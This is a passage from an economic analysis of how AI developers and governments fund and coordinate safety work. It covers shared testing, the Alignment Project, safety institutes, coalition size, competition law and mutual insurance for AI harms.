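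*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. The first is that a rival might learn about a model's weaknesses, or copy its abilities by training a cheaper model on its answers (distillation). This is less convincing than it sounds, because the companies already sell access to the models the deal covered. A rival would learn much more only if it also got higher usage limits or a version with fewer safeguards.

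Liability looks like a harder problem. If a competitor warns a company in writing about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning can become evidence in court. Elon Musk, who supports tests by competitors, sees this as an advantage because fear of liability would make companies take warnings seriously. But that fear also makes a company less willing to receive them. Ehsan notes that a rule requiring every developer to accept outside tests would remove the advantage of staying out.

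Rivalry also gives each company a reason to put less effort into testing the other's product, since finding a serious flaw helps the rival sell a better one. Two equal companies can avoid this problem by exchanging tests of similar quality, but a company with better testers gives more than it gets. It might want a payment for the difference, but the reported terms don't include one.

### Government money

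In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under human control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the government put the total at £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, about a fifth.

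The project is roughly three times as large as the AI Safety Fund and also pays outside researchers. A government that starts with its own money partly solves the problem of who goes first. It could get more from companies by promising to match their contributions. If it added a pound for every pound a company gave, a pound's worth of research would cost the company 50 pence, so a company that valued that research at 60 pence would want to pay. The American government supported SEMATECH in a similar way, although members had to pay their dues.

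Governments also run their own testing institutes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety and link their institutes, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each government pays for its own institute, and the amounts differ widely. According to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, Britain gave its institute's predecessor an initial £100 million, while Singapore's institute gets 10 million Singapore dollars a year. Once an institute develops a way to test a model, others can use it at almost no cost. Olson and Zeckhauser would expect the governments that worry most about AI to do most of this work and the others to rely on them. The two budgets fit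 that expectation but are much too little evidence to confirm it.

### How the arrangements compare

The table compares the main arrangements with the conditions that matter in theory. Nobody has measured how much each participant values the results, so the column on who benefits is a judgement.

| Arrangement | Who benefits most | Side payments | Can it exclude non-payers? | Can others see who pays? | What a leaver loses | Rivalry over results |
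|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | All developers and the public | None between donors | No | Names and total only | Nothing, since donors have already paid | Low |
| Forum's information exchange | Members that attackers target most | None announced | Yes | Not from outside | The others' warnings | Moderate |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Leading developers, if buyers trust it | Undecided | Only if buyers or regulators require approval | Undecided | Its approval | High |
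| OpenAI-Anthropic tests (abandoned) | The company with weaker testers | None reported | Yes | Yes, between the two | The other's tests | High |
| Alignment Project | All developers and the public | None between funders | Mostly not | Total and some shares | Influence over grants | Low |
| Safety institutes | Countries with weaker institutes | None announced | Partly | Through national budgets | Others' methods and findings | Low between allies |

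The existing funded arrangements produce results that give no company much advantage over its rivals. The arrangements that would reveal most about a competitor's models are either still being planned or have collapsed. This is what we would expect if rivalry were the main obstacle, but two failed or unfinished projects are too few to establish that it is.

Joint safety funding is tiny compared with what developers spend on building AI. IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026) reports that Google and Anthropic have committed $26 billion to SpaceX for computing power. The AI Safety Fund is less than 0.05 per cent of that. A smaller developer, Reflection AI, is paying SpaceX $150 million a month, so the fund would cover less than two and a half days of its bill. If Google and Anthropic set aside 1 per cent of their commitment for joint safety research,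 they would provide $260 million, more than twenty times the fund.

Developers' contributions to joint funds understate their spending on safety, because they do most of their safety research in their own laboratories and don't publish comparable figures for it. The neutrality theorem also suggests that a larger contribution may not increase total spending, since a company could cut its own research by the same amount. This is less of a problem with grants to independent teams, because a company's own staff can't replace an outsider's independent judgement.

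If the Forum's members were six identical actors and safety depended on the sum of their efforts, the theory predicts that a full-effort agreement would keep only three of them. By the formula for modest agreements given earlier, all six could stay in an agreement that required up to 56 per cent of the effort that would maximise their joint payoff. Adding SpaceX as a seventh member would lower this limit to 49 per cent.

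| Agreement among seven identical actors | Units provided |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Three members at full effort | 13 |
| Six members at 56 per cent of full effort | 21 |
| Seven members at 49 per cent of full effort | 24 |

So a broad, undemanding agreement can achieve more than a narrow, ambitious one. The Forum has asked little of its members and had kept six of them as of June 2026, which fits the formula but is only weak support for it. The Forum's fees are so low that a company might keep paying them just for the publicity, and nobody knows whether the Forum has increased its members' safety work. In the laboratory, halving students' obligations didn't produce larger agreements.

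The Standards Authority would start with three members, the most that can sustain full effort if they are equal. Its founders would then have to decide whether to weaken the standards to attract more companies or keep them high and accept that some will stay out.

### Could the leaders use a joint body to keep others out?

In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to letting the leading companies write them. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that it could look like "moat digging" when companies seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations.

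The objection has a sound economic basis. If a standard requires tests that cost $10 million per model, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The larger company might welcome the requirement even if the tests did not improve safety. SEMATECH's minimum dues deterred small chip producers in the same way.

Charging dues in proportion to revenue and exempting models well short of the frontier would both reduce the burden on small companies. The Authority plans to decide itself which models count as frontier models. A narrow definition would spare small developers, but founders who controlled the definition could also change it when a rival came close. Giving outsiders a say in that decision would answer Gomez better than promising to act in good faith.

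A company slightly behind the leaders can still qualify for the Forum, which counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. But existing members fill the whole governing board, and an applicant must satisfy them about its safety record.

Some leading companies may see little need for a joint body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating. But those reasons cover only the harm developers expect to suffer themselves, and the public would bear much of the damage from a large accident. Zuckerberg's view might mean that Meta places a low value on joint safety work, but a company that hoped to pay less would say the same thing.

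### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down agree to produce less, at least for a time, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Lawyers have warned that joint slowing could break American law, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, thought they didn't need one. He compared their work to airlines' cooperation on safety, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026).

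Both can be right if they have different activities in mind. Since 1984, American law has treated joint research leniently when companies register it with the authorities. Courts must weigh the research's benefits against any harm to competition, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than three times that amount. The Forum's members already share information about threats while complying with competition law. But the registration rules for research do not clearly protect a joint pause in development.

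In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, joint research lowers prices when most results would leak to rivals anyway. Rivals can use all published safety research, so firms that fund it together are mostly solving a free-rider problem. A joint pause is harder to judge, because both a useful pause and an ordinary cartel can raise the companies' profits. Ferguson therefore has good reason to ask the companies for more than assurances. Linking the pause to a published safety measure, with a date or test that ends the pause, would help distinguish it from a cartel.

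Uncertainty about the law can deter useful cooperation even if a court would eventually allow it. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. In September Kitson reported that the proposal was part of a defence bill but that Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation by the end of the year. Such an exemption would make the Forum's current work legally safer, but it would not permit a slowdown.

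### Who is outside

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was not a member of the Forum in June 2026, though it signed the White House accord. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and China did not sign the Seoul statement. The AI Safety Fund can pay for a useful test whether or not SpaceX contributes, but these absences threaten restraint much more because it is a weakest-link good. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that China would use it to get ahead.

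*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three groups that could develop standards together: the governments that signed at Seoul, a group that adds China, and one open to every country. The first group would agree most easily because its members trust one another more, but its standards would not bind some of the developers that matter most.

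*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, December 2026), the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, describes American and Chinese cooperation on AI safety as weak and full of mistrust. Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of development and proposes an international standards body modelled on those that govern global finance. Agreeing on how to test a model requires less trust than agreeing to pause, and a government that adopts a good test may be safer even if its rival does not adopt it.

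### Would mutual insurance work better?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that AI developers own an insurer together, as nuclear operators do. The main attraction is that this would give them a financial reason to pay for research that helps them all.

Suppose four developers each expect to pay 100 a year in claims for harm their models cause. A research project would cost 60 and cut each developer's claims by 20. No developer would fund it alone, because it would spend 60 to save 20. An insurer that all four owned would save 80, so it would fund the project. It could recover the cost through premiums, so no member could keep its cover without paying for the research.

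Shared insurance can also make a developer more careless. Without insurance, a developer would gain by paying 15 for a precaution that cuts its own claims by 30. If the four developers split all claims equally, it would save only 7.5 and would skip the precaution. The insurer would have to inspect each member and charge careless ones more, so members would need to show it how their models behave. They might give an insurer's confidential inspectors better access than they would give a competitor, much as nuclear operators let INPO see problems that they keep from the public.

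Four or five companies are a small pool, however, and a flaw common to several models could lead to claims against all of them at once. The insurer could also pay no more than its reserves plus what it could collect from its members. If a disaster caused ten times that much damage, other people would bear nine-tenths of the harm, and the members would have no financial reason to take that part into account.

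Membership would probably have to be compulsory, since the safest developer would have reason to leave if it thought its premiums were paying for the others' accidents. But if the law required this insurance, existing members could shut out a competitor by refusing to cover it. The insurer would therefore need to accept any developer that met a public standard, at a premium that someone other than its rivals could review.
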